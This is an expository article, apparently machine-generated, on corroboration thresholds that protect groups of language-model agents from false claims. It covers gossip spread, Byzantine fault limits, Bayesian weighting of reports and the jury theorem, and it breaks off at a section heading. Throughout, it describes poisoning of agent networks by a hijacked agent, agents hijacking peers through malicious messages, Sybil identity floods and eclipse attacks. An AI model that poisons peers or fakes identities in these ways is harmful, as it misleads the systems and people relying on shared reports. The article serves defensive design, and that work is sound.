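# Majority corroboration in untrusted multi-agent systems: waiting for several independent reports before acting, and what the wait costs

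## What the rule says and what it is meant to stop

Majority corroboration is a safety rule for groups of software agents that share information but may not all be trustworthy. An agent here is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that reads messages and observations, makes plans, and acts through software tools or a machine it controls. An agent that follows the rule waits to act on a new claim until several of its peers (the other agents it exchanges messages with) have independently reported it. The wait protects the group against a lone false message but also delays action on true ones, so the case for the rule depends on how those two effects compare.

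Suppose twelve drones are searching a town after an earthquake, with no controller directing them. Every few seconds, each drone contacts another at random and passes on what it knows. An attacker has taken over one drone and uses it to send a single false message, warning one other drone to keep away from the school because of a gas leak.

Suppose each drone believes the first message it hears. The drone that received the warning avoids the school and tells a second drone, and then those two tell two more. The number of honest drones that believe the claim can double every round (one cycle in which every agent may send and receive messages), from one to two, four and then eight, so all eleven could be avoiding the school by the fifth round. In practice it takes a little longer, because some messages go to drones that have already heard the warning. Nobody searches the school, even though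 the attacker did nothing after sending the first message.

Now suppose each drone waits for reports from three distinct peers before acting on a claim. This number is the corroboration threshold, k. The drone that received the warning has one report and needs two more, so it keeps the school on its search list and does not repeat the warning. No second peer confirms it. Even if the hijacked drone messages all eleven others many times, each of them will have heard the claim from only one peer.

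A report of a real leak is more likely to spread, though it doesn't always. If three drones fly over the school and detect gas, each can rely on its own sensor, and a fourth drone accepts the claim once it has heard from all three. The fourth drone then reports the leak too, followed by a fifth, and the report spreads faster as more drones repeat it. But if only one drone has been near the school, its true warning fails to spread, just as the false one did.

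### How gossip amplifies a false claim

Engineers call this kind of random, repeated exchange between pairs of machines gossip. Large databases such as Cassandra and Dynamo rely on it to keep track of which machines are up and what data they hold. It needs no central server, and it copes well with breakdowns because every piece of news travels by many routes at once. Khan, Habiba and Khan (2025), in *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI*, describe the spread with the logistic equation that epidemiologists use for infections:

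$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta I(t)\left(1 - \frac{I(t)}{N}\right)$$

Here I(t) is the number of agents that know the claim at time t, N is the size of the group, and β is the rate at which an informed agent passes the claim on. While I is small compared with N, the bracketed term is close to 1 and growth is exponential. Later, most contacts go to agents that already know the claim, so growth levels off. The time to reach everyone rises only with the logarithm of N. *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (Habiba and Khan, 2025) gives a figure of 15 rounds for 25,000 agents when each contacts three peers per round, which is under twenty seconds at one round per second.

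The equation is the same whether the claim is true or false. Habiba and Khan write that gossip spreads malicious information "with the same fervor as truth". The redundancy that makes gossip robust against breakdowns also lets a lie keep spreading when any single agent ignores it.

A broken machine that merely falls silent does little harm in such a network. The danger comes from compromised agents, which may send any message or none because an attacker controls them or they have malfunctioned. Researchers in distributed computing call these agents Byzantine. A digital signature shows which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but a hijacked drone can still validly sign a false report of a gas leak.

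The attack on the drones is a one-shot poisoning, in which the attacker plants a false claim once, through one agent or message, and relies on the others to believe it and pass it on. Groups of language-model agents are vulnerable to very similar attacks. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents partial views of an object being moved around, which together were enough to locate it. When all five were honest, a majority found the right place in 72.50% of runs. When one agent with key evidence lied, a majority of the other four found it in only 14.17%, and the honest agents kept circulating the false testimony even in runs where the liar left. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents publish articles that others could find by searching. Up to 96.0% of honest agents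 accepted a fabricated claim, and acceptance barely fell after the fabricators stopped. Practitioners worry about the same pattern. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, included spoofed messages between agents and cascading false signals in its top ten for agent systems.

### Relaying and accepting

In the drone example, the waiting drone declined to act on the warning or repeat it. These are separate choices. Accepting a claim means treating it as true and fit to act on. Relaying it means passing it on, which an agent could do while still undecided.

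The rule can fail if agents relay claims they haven't yet accepted. Suppose the hijacked drone falsely reports the leak to drones 2, 3 and 4. Drones 2 and 3 hold off on acting, as the rule requires, but both pass the warning to drone 4. Drone 4 has now heard the claim from three distinct peers, which meets the threshold of three, so it accepts the claim even though all three reports originated with the hijacked drone.

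Work on replicated databases long ago found a way to stop compromised machines from spreading false updates through honest ones. *On Diffusing Updates in a Byzantine Environment* (Malkhi, Mansour and Reiter) studies networks of replicas, machines that each keep a copy of the same data, in which fewer than t replicas are compromised. A replica that did not get an update from the original source accepts it, and starts passing it on, only after receiving it from at least t distinct others. The journal version, *Diffusion without false rumors* (Malkhi, Mansour and Reiter, 2003), applies the condition directly to relaying, so that an honest replica passes on an update only after hearing it from at least t others. The compromised replicas are too few to reach this threshold by themselves, so no honest replica ever relays their false updates. The drawback is that an honest replica still waiting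 for its last report does not help spread a true update.

An agent could instead relay a claim marked as hearsay, with a record of where it came from. The recipient could then count the original observers rather than the messengers, though errors or gaps in the record could make that count wrong.

### The rule in the December 2025 preprint

The name "majority corroboration" is used for AI agents in the December 2025 preprint by Khan and colleagues. They mainly propose running gossip as a background layer beneath existing standards for agent messages, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects language models to outside tools. They discuss the rule in one short subsection of a chapter on trust, where they write that agents should act on new information "only after receiving it from multiple independent peers" and that this mitigates one-shot poisoning.

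They list four uses: verifying environmental hazards in robotics, cross-checking intent signals when agents plan together, confirming that peers are available or have failed, and filtering out hallucinated or noisy perceptions. (A hallucination is a statement that a model produces with no basis in its input.)

The rule works only for claims that more than one agent can check, so it does not suit all four equally well. Several robots can look at a hazard, and they can separately check whether a peer has failed by trying to contact it. In Habiba and Khan's example, one agent gossips that "Agent Z failed", and a second opinion from a different neighbour raises confidence. Perception errors fit too, provided the agents do not all make the same error. Intent is harder to corroborate. When a robot announces that it will inspect a certain region, only that robot has first-hand knowledge of its plan.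 Its peers can repeat the announcement, which adds no evidence, or watch where the robot goes, but by then the planning is over. The same difficulty arises with one of the attacks that Khan and colleagues describe, in which an agent exaggerates its workload to avoid being given tasks.

Khan and colleagues justify the rule by saying that it "aligns with Bayesian consensus models, in which convergent evidence increases confidence". Bayesian reasoning revises the probability of a claim according to how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Several agreeing reports can raise that probability a great deal if their errors are unrelated. The passage cites no particular model and gives no formula, so it supports the general idea that agreement increases confidence but doesn't establish by how much.

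The passage's only sentence on cost is that corroboration "increases latency slightly but significantly enhances reliability". Latency here means the time between a claim's first appearance and an agent's action on it. The passage does not quantify "slightly" or "significantly", and it gives no threshold, no measurements, and no proof that the rule blocks any given attack.

The rest of the paper does not supply them. The introduction mentions benchmarks and results, but the benchmarking chapter only proposes things to measure, and the experiments chapter states that it "does not report empirical results". The two planned simulations, of a factory with five machines and a disaster zone with ten drones and robots, compare direct messaging with and without gossip. Neither includes a compromised agent or varies how many reports an agent waits for, though a separate list of proposed tests mentions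 injecting false information. The main proposed measure of delay is the expected number of rounds until 95% of agents have received a fact, but under this rule an agent may receive a fact long before it is allowed to act on it. Khan and colleagues list as limitations that their framework assumes honest participants and still lacks a rigorous security model.

The paper's own worked example conflicts with the rule. In a small factory of four agents, a quality-inspection agent notices a spike in defects at one workstation and gossips it as high priority. When the report reaches the robotic arm, the arm slows to 80% of its speed, and another agent reroutes materials. Both act on a single agent's report. With a threshold of two independent reports, neither would have changed anything, because no other agent was inspecting for defects. This may just be an oversight in the example, but the factory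 is an ordinary one, and the rule as written would have kept it from responding to a real fault.

### What "majority" could mean

The rule is called majority corroboration, but Khan and colleagues describe it as requiring only "multiple" peers. Perhaps they mean "several". Their wording fits three different rules, which can lead to different decisions on the same messages.

The simplest rule is to wait for a fixed number of reports. Habiba and Khan proposed this in August 2025 under the name k-confirmations, and they suggest confirmation from two sources for disaster response. The number doesn't depend on the size of the group, and the agent needs to know nothing about the group as a whole. The context makes clear that the reports must come from different peers, although the paper's wording, hearing an update "k times from other peers", could also be read as letting one agent confirm its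 own report by repeating it. Habiba and Khan add the condition that there are not too many colluding bad actors, but they don't say how many would be too many.

A true majority means more than half of the peers asked, so a drone that polls its ten nearest neighbours would need six to confirm the leak. Ordinary gossip has no polling step. News arrives from whichever peers happen to call, and those with nothing to report stay silent. A drone that has never been near the school cannot confirm a leak there, and if its silence counts as a "no", a true warning from three eyewitnesses loses by seven to three. The agent must also know who belongs to the group. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, point out that any guarantee based on the fraction of malicious members is incomplete until the system defines membership, since agents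 in open systems can join or be created during the work.

The version from distributed computing requires reports from f + 1 distinct agents when at most f are compromised, so that at least one report comes from an agent that is not. With two compromised drones, three reports are enough, whatever the size of the group. The threshold t of Malkhi and colleagues is the same rule in different notation. The Certified Propagation Algorithm also uses this rule, and *Reliable Broadcast in Dynamic Networks with Locally Bounded Byzantine Failures* (2018) sets it out step by step. A node stores a message until f + 1 distinct neighbours have sent it a copy, and only then delivers and forwards it.

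The difficulty is that somebody has to know f, or at least an upper limit on it. The reports in these protocols also confirm less than a drone needs to know. A database replica needs to establish only that the proper source issued an update. The source is authoritative, so *Efficient update diffusion in Byzantine environments* (Malkhi, Rodeh and colleagues, 2001) lets a replica accept an update at once if it comes directly from the source. With that exception, the other drones would accept the hijacked drone's warning at once, because that drone is the source of the warning. One honest reporter also gives less assurance here than in a database. Yu and colleagues note that "honest" describes an agent's role and does not guarantee accurate judgments, so an honest agent can believe a false claim and repeat it in good faith.

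### Each agent decides for itself

The word "consensus" often comes up in discussions of this rule, but in distributed computing it usually refers to a different problem, in which the members of a group have to settle on one common answer. *Broadcast Using Certified Propagation Algorithm in Presence of Byzantine Faults* (2012) lists the standard conditions for a message that one node broadcasts to the rest. Every fault-free node must eventually decide on a value, and all of them must decide on the same one. If the sender is fault-free, that value must be the one it sent.

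Majority corroboration requires none of this. Drone 4 may have three reports of a leak and turn away from the school while drone 9, with only two, flies on towards it. Both have followed the rule correctly. Drone 9 may never get its third report, and the rule does not require it ever to reach a decision.

Agreement alone would not protect the drones either. Under the broadcast conditions, a faulty sender can make all the honest nodes agree on something false, because the last condition applies only to honest senders. Malkhi and colleagues make the same point about earlier broadcast protocols, in which correct replicas could agree on an arbitrary update from a faulty one. In the setting they study, replicas accept only updates that at least t correct replicas held from the start.

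Temporary disagreement between agents is mostly harmless when they only need to avoid a hazard. It matters when their actions have to be coordinated, as when two drones carry one load and only one has accepted that the route is blocked. Khan and colleagues recognise this limit for gossip in general, and leave tasks that need a strict common order of events to consensus protocols.

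## How many reports to require, and from whom

Compromised agents cannot get a false claim accepted by themselves as long as the corroboration threshold, k, is larger than their number, f:

$$k \ge f + 1$$

Researchers call this a safety condition, because it rules out a bad outcome. A drone that never acted on anything would satisfy it too, so the rule also needs a liveness condition, under which the drone eventually does act. Compromised drones may keep quiet about a real leak, so all k reports may have to come from honest peers. Let h be the number of honest peers that know of the leak and will answer. The drone is sure to act only if h is at least k, which gives

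$$f + 1 \le k \le h$$

A threshold can fit between these limits only if h is larger than f. If two honest drones have detected a real leak and two compromised drones can invent one, a true warning and a false one would each produce two reports, so no one could tell them apart by counting reports.

Malkhi and colleagues' storage system, Fleet, sends every update to a group of servers large enough to include as many correct ones as the threshold requires, so enough correct servers can confirm it. Drones searching for gas leaks have no such guarantee, because a leak may occur where fewer than three uncompromised drones pass. The nearest equivalent is to send five drones over every building, so that three uncompromised ones pass even if two are compromised, but this makes the search much slower.

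*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) uses the same count for a service that runs on several replicas. A client sends a request, each replica carries it out, and the client accepts a result once f + 1 different replicas have returned it with valid signatures. The service needs at least 3f + 1 replicas. This is because f of its n replicas may never reply, so it has to go ahead with the other n − f. But the silent replicas may be honest ones on slow connections, in which case f of the replies come from faulty replicas. The n − 2f honest replies outnumber the faulty ones only if n is greater than 3f. A drone waiting for hazard reports can keep searching while some peers are silent, so it can manage with 2f + 1 peers if every honest one can observe the hazard.

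One honest reply is enough for Castro and Liskov's client because the replicas start in the same state and compute deterministically, so an honest replica cannot return a wrong result. An honest drone can still send a wrong report if its gas sensor is faulty. If as many as e honest peers might make the same mistake, the threshold has to rise to f + e + 1, and so does the number of honest witnesses.

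### When f is known, unknown or growing

The three readings of "majority" differ most in how they cope with uncertainty about f. If the operator knows that at most two drones are compromised (f = 2), f + 1 gives the smallest safe threshold, three. A fixed threshold is safe if it is at least three. A true majority of eleven peers is six, which would protect against up to five compromised drones, but six honest drones must then detect the leak before anyone else acts on it. That is a heavy requirement when at most two drones are compromised, since three reports would be enough.

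If f is unknown, the operator has to guess an upper limit, which turns the f + 1 reading into a fixed threshold. That threshold stays the same as the group grows, even though a larger group gives an attacker more targets. A true majority grows with the group and doesn't require an estimate of f, only the assumption that at least half of the peers asked are honest.

*Byzantine Agreement with Unknown Participants and Failures* (Khanchandani and Wattenhofer, 2021) requires a smaller share of matching reports, one third. Every honest agent announces itself in the first round. Each agent then counts the distinct agents it has heard from, and once a third of them have sent the same message, it knows that at least one of the senders is honest. Suppose three of ten agents are compromised. If those three stay silent, they spread nothing false. If all three send a false claim, the count rises to ten,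 and the claim needs four senders (a third of ten, rounded up), which is one more than the compromised agents can supply.

The proof requires that fewer than a third of the agents are compromised and that messages arrive within a known time. Khanchandani and Wattenhofer also prove that agents knowing neither n nor f cannot reliably reach agreement if message delays have no limit. Gossip does not fit these requirements well, because a drone may wait many rounds before a particular peer contacts it. A drone that has so far heard only from itself and two compromised peers has a count of three, so it would accept a claim on a single report.

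The problem is worse if f, the number of compromised agents, grows. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that the classical guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents, partly because those guarantees assume that f is fixed and known. A hijacked agent can hijack its peers by sending them malicious instructions in ordinary messages. If one drone is compromised at the start and the number doubles each round, a threshold of three fails in the second round, and a majority threshold of six fails only one round later.

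Castro and Liskov give a partial answer for replicated services in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), where they restore replicas periodically, even when nobody suspects a fault. The service can then survive any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the replicas fail within any one window, which can be as short as a few minutes. For a corroboration rule, f would become the number of agents an attacker can take over between resets. Periodic resets help against an attacker who breaks into machines one at a time, but much less against instructions that spread in seconds. A reset that keeps an agent's stored memory may also keep the attacker's text.

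### A worked example with five peers

Often an operator can't put a firm limit on f but can roughly estimate how likely each agent is to be compromised. That estimate is enough to calculate how often a threshold will fail.

Suppose a drone asks five peers about a hazard at the school. Each peer has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. A compromised peer always reports a hazard when there is none and never reports a real one. An honest peer never reports a false hazard and detects a real one with probability 0.7.

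When there is no hazard, the drone takes false action if at least k of the five peers are compromised:

$$P(\text{false action}) = \sum_{i=k}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, 0.1^{i}\, 0.9^{5-i}$$

When there is a hazard, a peer reports it only if the peer is honest and has detected the hazard, which has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Replacing 0.1 and 0.9 with 0.63 and 0.37 in the same formula gives the probability that the drone correctly acts.

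| Reports required (k) | False action when there is no hazard | Correct action when there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 93% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10% |

Going from one report to three cuts false action by a factor of almost fifty, but it raises the share of real hazards that the drone ignores from under 1% to 27%. This is because each peer has a 37% chance of not reporting a real hazard: 10% because it is compromised and 27% because it is honest but missed the hazard. With a threshold of one, the drone fails to act only if all five peers are silent. With a threshold of three, it fails to act if three or more are silent. On average, 3.15 peers report a real hazard, which is barely above the threshold of three.

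Most of that loss comes from honest peers that missed the hazard. With no compromised peers, the drone would still act on only 84% of real hazards at a threshold of three. If honest peers never missed a hazard, it would act on 99% even with the compromised peers present. Better sensors would therefore improve the figures in the right-hand column more than better security would.

Asking more peers reduces both kinds of error. With ten peers and a threshold of five, false action falls to 0.16% and correct action rises to 88%, both better than with three out of five. This takes more messages and time, and the drone needs ten peers that are in a position to know whether there is a hazard. The best threshold also depends on how common hazards are and how much harm each kind of error does.

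All these figures depend on peers becoming compromised independently. Suppose all five share one flaw, which an attacker has a 10% chance of exploiting. Then either none is compromised or all are, and the chance of false action is 10% at every threshold from one to five. Castro and Liskov also assume that their replicas fail independently, and they recommend different software, passwords and administrators for each machine to make that assumption more realistic. In a later article, they warn that replication brings little benefit when failures are strongly correlated.

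### What a signature proves

The example also depends on the five reports coming from five different peers. Without some check on senders, one hijacked drone could send five messages under five names. Digital signatures prevent this. Each agent signs its messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature against a matching public key, so the hijacked drone cannot sign as drone 7 unless it has drone 7's secret key. Any rule that counts distinct peers needs signatures or some other reliable way to tell who sent each message.

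A signature shows only that someone with the key signed the message, so Khan and colleagues go too far when they write that signatures "ensure that updates originate from legitimate agents". Credentials can leak, as they did on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz could access about 1.5 million of the tokens that agents used to prove their identity, and anyone with a valid token could act as the agent it belonged to.

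A signature does not show that a message is true. In a database, one copy signed by the source could replace corroboration, no matter which replica forwards it. (Malkhi and colleagues chose not to use signatures, partly to avoid the work of distributing keys and the computation needed to sign every message.) But a lying agent "signs its own lie" (Ghosh, *PCM*, 2026), so hazard reports still need corroboration.

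Ghosh tested this with 926 messages between agents, 712 of them false. Agent2Agent, a widely used message standard from Google, accepted all 712 false messages. Models of six deployed protocols, some of which check signatures, accepted between 504 and 712. Ghosh's own protocol accepted ten. It requires each claim to include records from a log that a separate service keeps and the sending agent cannot write to. Those ten messages cited real events that were later undone, such as a software test that passed but then failed after the code changed.

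Having a service log events as they happen is an alternative to corroboration, since one well-documented report is then enough. This suits claims such as "the tests passed" or "a person approved this refund", because the service can record those events itself. It works less well for a gas leak, because a perfect record of a sensor's reading doesn't show that the reading was right. It also fails if the service is compromised.

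### One attacker with many identities

Two valid signatures from two different keys may come from one party, because anyone can generate as many keys as they like. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this problem its name and describes how one party can present itself to a network as many. The hijacked drone could invent drones 13, 14 and 15, give each its own key, and meet a threshold of three by itself. The f in the safety condition has to count false identities, so one compromised machine can make f as large as its operator wants.

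Douceur asked whether a network could detect one machine posing as many members without a central authority. One approach gives every identity a task that uses up real resources, such as a puzzle with a time limit. An attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as 100 members. The network also has to test everyone at the same time. If it tests newcomers as they arrive, one machine can solve the puzzles one after another and collect identities without limit.

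Another approach is to admit any new member that q existing members vouch for. This applies majority corroboration to the claim "this is a separate agent", and it fails in the same way once q attackers are inside, because they can vouch for any number of invented members. If honest members run their tests at different times, an attacker can also show a different identity to each group of q members and get each group to vouch for the one it saw. With eleven honest drones and three vouchers required, a single weak attacker could gain three identities, exactly enough to meet a threshold of three reports. Douceur concluded that without a central authority Sybil attacks are always possible, except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that no large network meets.

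The attack is easier still with software agents. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that the site had more than 1.6 million registered agents, but Wiz's researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind them. One of those researchers said his agent had registered a million accounts. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site did not limit how fast accounts could be registered. With so many agents per owner, the number of accounts on such a site is a very poor measure of how many people are behind them. The ratio doesn't show that anyone was attacking, since people may run many agents for ordinary reasons and the researcher's test accounts may make up much of the total.

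Some systems do not check identity. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes workflows that identify an agent only by its place in the sequence of steps, so any process that responds at the right point passes for the real agent. This weakness appeared in 77 (52.4%) of the study's recorded runs.

### Raising the cost of an identity

A network can require money or computing time for each identity. If each requires c, an attacker needs at least kc to meet a threshold of k, which deters attacks that would gain less than that. But honest members must meet the same requirement, and one low enough for a small operator will not stop a rich attacker. A network can also give newcomers less influence until they have built up a record. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents edit, starts every new identity at the minimum weight. This limits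 each identity's influence, but an attacker can create thousands at almost no cost, so the protocol also needs measures such as rate limits.

Admission control reintroduces a central authority. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) requires every agent identity to belong to a legal entity whose existence has been verified. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends tying each agent to a responsible person, with at most one root credential per person, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely. But it notes that somebody usually has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive, and that the authority has to find and cancel lost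 or stolen identities.

The owner of a closed fleet of twelve drones can do this easily by issuing only twelve keys. On the open internet, there may be nobody to issue them. Reid and colleagues point out that a commercial platform can give credentials to its own agents, but agents that people host themselves have no comparable issuer, and nobody can force them to get credentials.

Admission control also doesn't settle what the agent should count. If it counts owners, a fleet of drones with one owner can never supply more than one report. If it counts machines, an attacker who breaks into the owner's control system can supply a report from every drone. The agent should count whatever an attacker would have to compromise separately, which depends on the attack. Even separate, honest agents may have based their reports on the same piece of evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026)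 distinguishes this problem from that of one party creating many identities.

### When the attacker chooses the peers

An agent can also protect itself by choosing at random which peers to hear from. Gossip protocols already do this. In the design by Khan and colleagues, each agent picks from a short, changing list of peers it keeps. An attacker who controls a few agents in a large network therefore cannot count on reaching any particular victim with enough of them.

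This protection weakens as the share of hostile identities on the list grows. If 10% are hostile, a drone that picks five identities and requires three reports takes false action 0.9% of the time, as in the table. The rate rises to 16% when 30% are hostile, and to 50% when half are.

Attackers on cryptocurrency networks have learned to take over the list from which a node picks its peers. *Security Analysis of Bitcoin's V2 Transport Protocol* (2026) defines an eclipse attack as one that isolates a single node from the network, usually to control what information reaches it. *Are Unreachable Nodes Truly Safe?* (2026) outlines the original method against Bitcoin. The attacker fills the victim's store of addresses with its own, occupies the victim's incoming connections, and waits for the victim to restart. The victim then picks new peers from a list made up mostly of the attacker's addresses.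 The attack does not always require large resources. *Eclipse Attacks on Ethereum's Peer-to-Peer Network* (2026) describes one on an older version of Ethereum's software that needed only two machines.

Raising k does not protect an agent in an eclipse, because f counts the compromised identities among the peers the agent actually hears from, and in an eclipse all of those peers are compromised. If the drone hears from five peers, the attacker can supply five false reports and satisfy any threshold up to five. If the threshold is higher than five, the drone never acts on any report. The attacker can also withhold true warnings, so the liveness condition fails at every threshold.

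The attacker may not need a compromised agent. Suppose a thousand honest drones each have a 1% chance of wrongly detecting gas at the school. A drone that hears from five of them at random will get three or more false readings about once in 100,000 tries. But roughly ten of the thousand have a false reading at any time, and an attacker who controls the directory or message router can connect the drone to five of those. The drone then avoids a school where there is no gas, even though every report is honest, separately made and validly signed.

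## What agreeing reports are worth in probability terms

When a drone has received three reports of a hazard, the probability that the hazard is real depends on how common hazards are, as well as on the error rates in the five-peer example. Suppose 1% of 10,000 buildings have a hazard. A drone that requires three reports out of five avoids about 73 of the 100 hazardous buildings and about 85 of the 9,900 safe ones. So more than half of the buildings it avoids are safe, even though it has only a 0.9% chance of wrongly avoiding any one safe building.

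### Updating the odds

Bayes' theorem is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Each peer's behaviour multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that behaviour if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false:

$$\frac{P(H \mid m_1,\dots,m_n)}{P(\neg H \mid m_1,\dots,m_n)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(m_i \mid H)}{P(m_i \mid \neg H)}$$

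Here H is the claim that there is a hazard, and mᵢ is whether peer i reported it or stayed silent. Multiplying one ratio per peer is correct only if the reports are independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated once we fix whether H is true.

In the example, a peer reports a real hazard with probability 0.63 and a nonexistent one with probability 0.1, so a report multiplies the odds by 6.3. A peer stays silent about a real hazard with probability 0.37 and stays silent when there is none with probability 0.9, so a silence multiplies the odds by 0.41. Starting from 1%, the five peers' answers lead to these probabilities:

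| Reports | Silences | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.012 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 42 | 30% |
| 4 | 1 | 648 | 87% |
| 5 | 0 | 9,924 | 99% |

When only two of three agents report a hazard, their reports raise its probability thirtyfold, but hazards are so rare that it is still less likely than not.

If the drone ignored the two silences and multiplied only the ratios for the three reports, it would arrive at 72% instead of 30%. But a silence should count this much only if the peer had a chance to detect the hazard and report it. Otherwise the silence has a ratio close to 1, and the receiving drone can leave it out.

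### How sure to be before acting

Whether 30% is enough depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let p be the probability of a hazard, L(false) the loss from a false action and L(missed) the loss from a missed one, both measured against the right choice. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L(false), and not acting has an expected loss of p × L(missed). Acting is better when the first is smaller, which rearranges to

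$$p > \frac{L(\text{false})}{L(\text{false}) + L(\text{missed})}$$

If both mistakes are equally bad, the drone should act when the probability is above 50%, which takes four reports out of five. If flying into gas could set off an explosion, a missed action might be nine times as bad as a false one. The threshold is then 10%, and three reports are enough. If people may be trapped in the school and nobody else will look for them, a false action might be nine times as bad as a missed one. The threshold is then 90%, and four reports fall just short at 87%.

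So one corroboration threshold for every kind of claim will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Economists have studied the same problem in expert advice. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision*, the best decision rule depends on the decision maker's preferences and biases and on the advisers' competence. It may be a simple majority, a larger majority, a weighted vote or the word of a single expert.

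### When counting reports is enough

In the five-peer example, the drone loses nothing by counting. Every peer has the same two ratios, so it makes no difference which of them reported. Each time a report replaces a silence, the odds rise by a factor of 6.3/0.41, or about 15. More reports always mean a higher probability, and a rule of the form "act when the probability exceeds τ" is therefore the same as a rule of the form "act on at least k reports out of n". Writing λᵣ for the ratio of a report and λₛ for that of a silence, the smallest sufficient count is the first whole number k that satisfies

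$$k > \frac{\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} - \ln\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} - n\ln\lambda_s}{\ln\lambda_r - \ln\lambda_s}$$

With the example's figures and a τ of 50%, this comes to k > 0.33n + 1.7. If about a third of the peers report a hazard, their reports and the other peers' silence cancel out, and the odds don't change. The drone needs the other 1.7 reports because hazards are rare. With five peers, it needs two reports if half of all buildings have a hazard, three if 10% do, four if 1% do, and all five if 0.1% do.

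A majority has no special status in this calculation. With five peers and a 1% prior (the probability before any reports arrive), a majority of three is one report too few. With a hundred peers, 35 reports would be enough, 16 fewer than a majority, if the drones' errors really were unrelated.

Another weakness of a fixed threshold is that the drone may not know how many peers could have reported. The probability is 72% if three of three peers report, 30% if three of five do, and 0.5% if three of ten do, which is lower than before anyone reported. An agent that waits for k confirmations and ignores peers that looked and found nothing cannot tell these cases apart.

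The f + 1 rule avoids this problem by also assuming that at most f peers can be compromised and that honest peers never report a false hazard. If f = 2, three false reports are impossible, so the likelihood ratio is infinite and three reports prove the claim, however rare hazards are and however many peers stayed silent. If the limit of two is only an estimate, the prior matters again.

### Peers that differ in reliability

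Counting reports is not enough when some peers are more reliable than others, because a count gives every report the same weight. Suppose one peer has a gas sensor that detects 95% of hazards and a 2% chance of being compromised. Its report multiplies the odds of a hazard by 47. Another peer has an ordinary sensor and a 30% chance of being compromised, so its report multiplies the odds by only 1.6. It would take eight reports like the second to match one like the first.

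The remedy is to add up weights. Taking logarithms turns the product of ratios into a sum, in which each report adds the logarithm of its own ratio. Nitzan and Paroush derived the best-known version in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). They considered a group choosing between two options, where each member has some probability p of identifying the better one. The best rule is a weighted majority in which each member's weight is proportional to

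$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

*The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* assumes that the members' abilities are known, that they want the same outcome, that they vote independently, and that the two options are symmetric. Hazard reports do not meet the last condition, because hazards are rare and a report is stronger evidence than a silence. A drone would therefore need to weight each peer's reports and silences separately.

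A simple majority can still be the best rule if the members' abilities are not too different, and *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* specifies when this is so. In a group of three drones, one that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9, and two that are right 75% of the time have odds of 3 each, which multiply to 9, so the best drone's opinion exactly balances the other two. If it were any more accurate, the group should follow it even when both of the others disagree.

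Weights also give an attacker a target. A single report from the peer with the good sensor raises the probability of a hazard from 1% to 32%, enough to trigger action if the threshold is 10%. One-shot poisoning would work again for anyone who hijacked that peer. The calculation includes a 2% chance of compromise, but that may be far too low for the peer with the most influence, because an attacker who knows the weights will concentrate on it. A drone can limit the damage by requiring a minimum number of distinct peers as well as a minimum total weight.

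The weight of a report may also depend on its content. McGrew, in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, gives the example of a woman who announces the winner of a lottery with 100 tickets. She is truthful about 75% of the time, but her brother owns ticket 1 and has threatened her to make her announce it. If she names ticket 1, the probability that it won is only about 8%. If she names ticket 2, against her own interest, the probability that it won is 83%. Similarly, an agent's report that it is too busy for another task is weaker evidence than its report that it is free.

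### Condorcet's jury theorem

Khan and colleagues write that "convergent evidence increases confidence", an idea that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, put in mathematical form in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers. If the members vote independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 84% in a group of five and 92% in a group of eleven.

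The theorem also implies that adding members makes a majority vote less reliable when each member is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time with five members and 25% with eleven.

In the example, peers report 63% of real hazards, so a large group would almost always produce a majority when a hazard is present. If their sensors detected only half of all hazards, 45% of peers would report one on average, and a majority rule would miss more hazards as the group grew, even though most of the drones are honest. A report would still be four and a half times as likely with a hazard as without one, so a large group could separate the two cases very well by acting whenever more than about a quarter of its peers reported.

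The jury theorem gives the probability that a majority will be right, calculated before anyone votes. A drone deciding whether to act on three reports out of five needs the probability that the claim is true given those reports, which the theorem doesn't provide because it also depends on the prior.

### What makes witnesses independent

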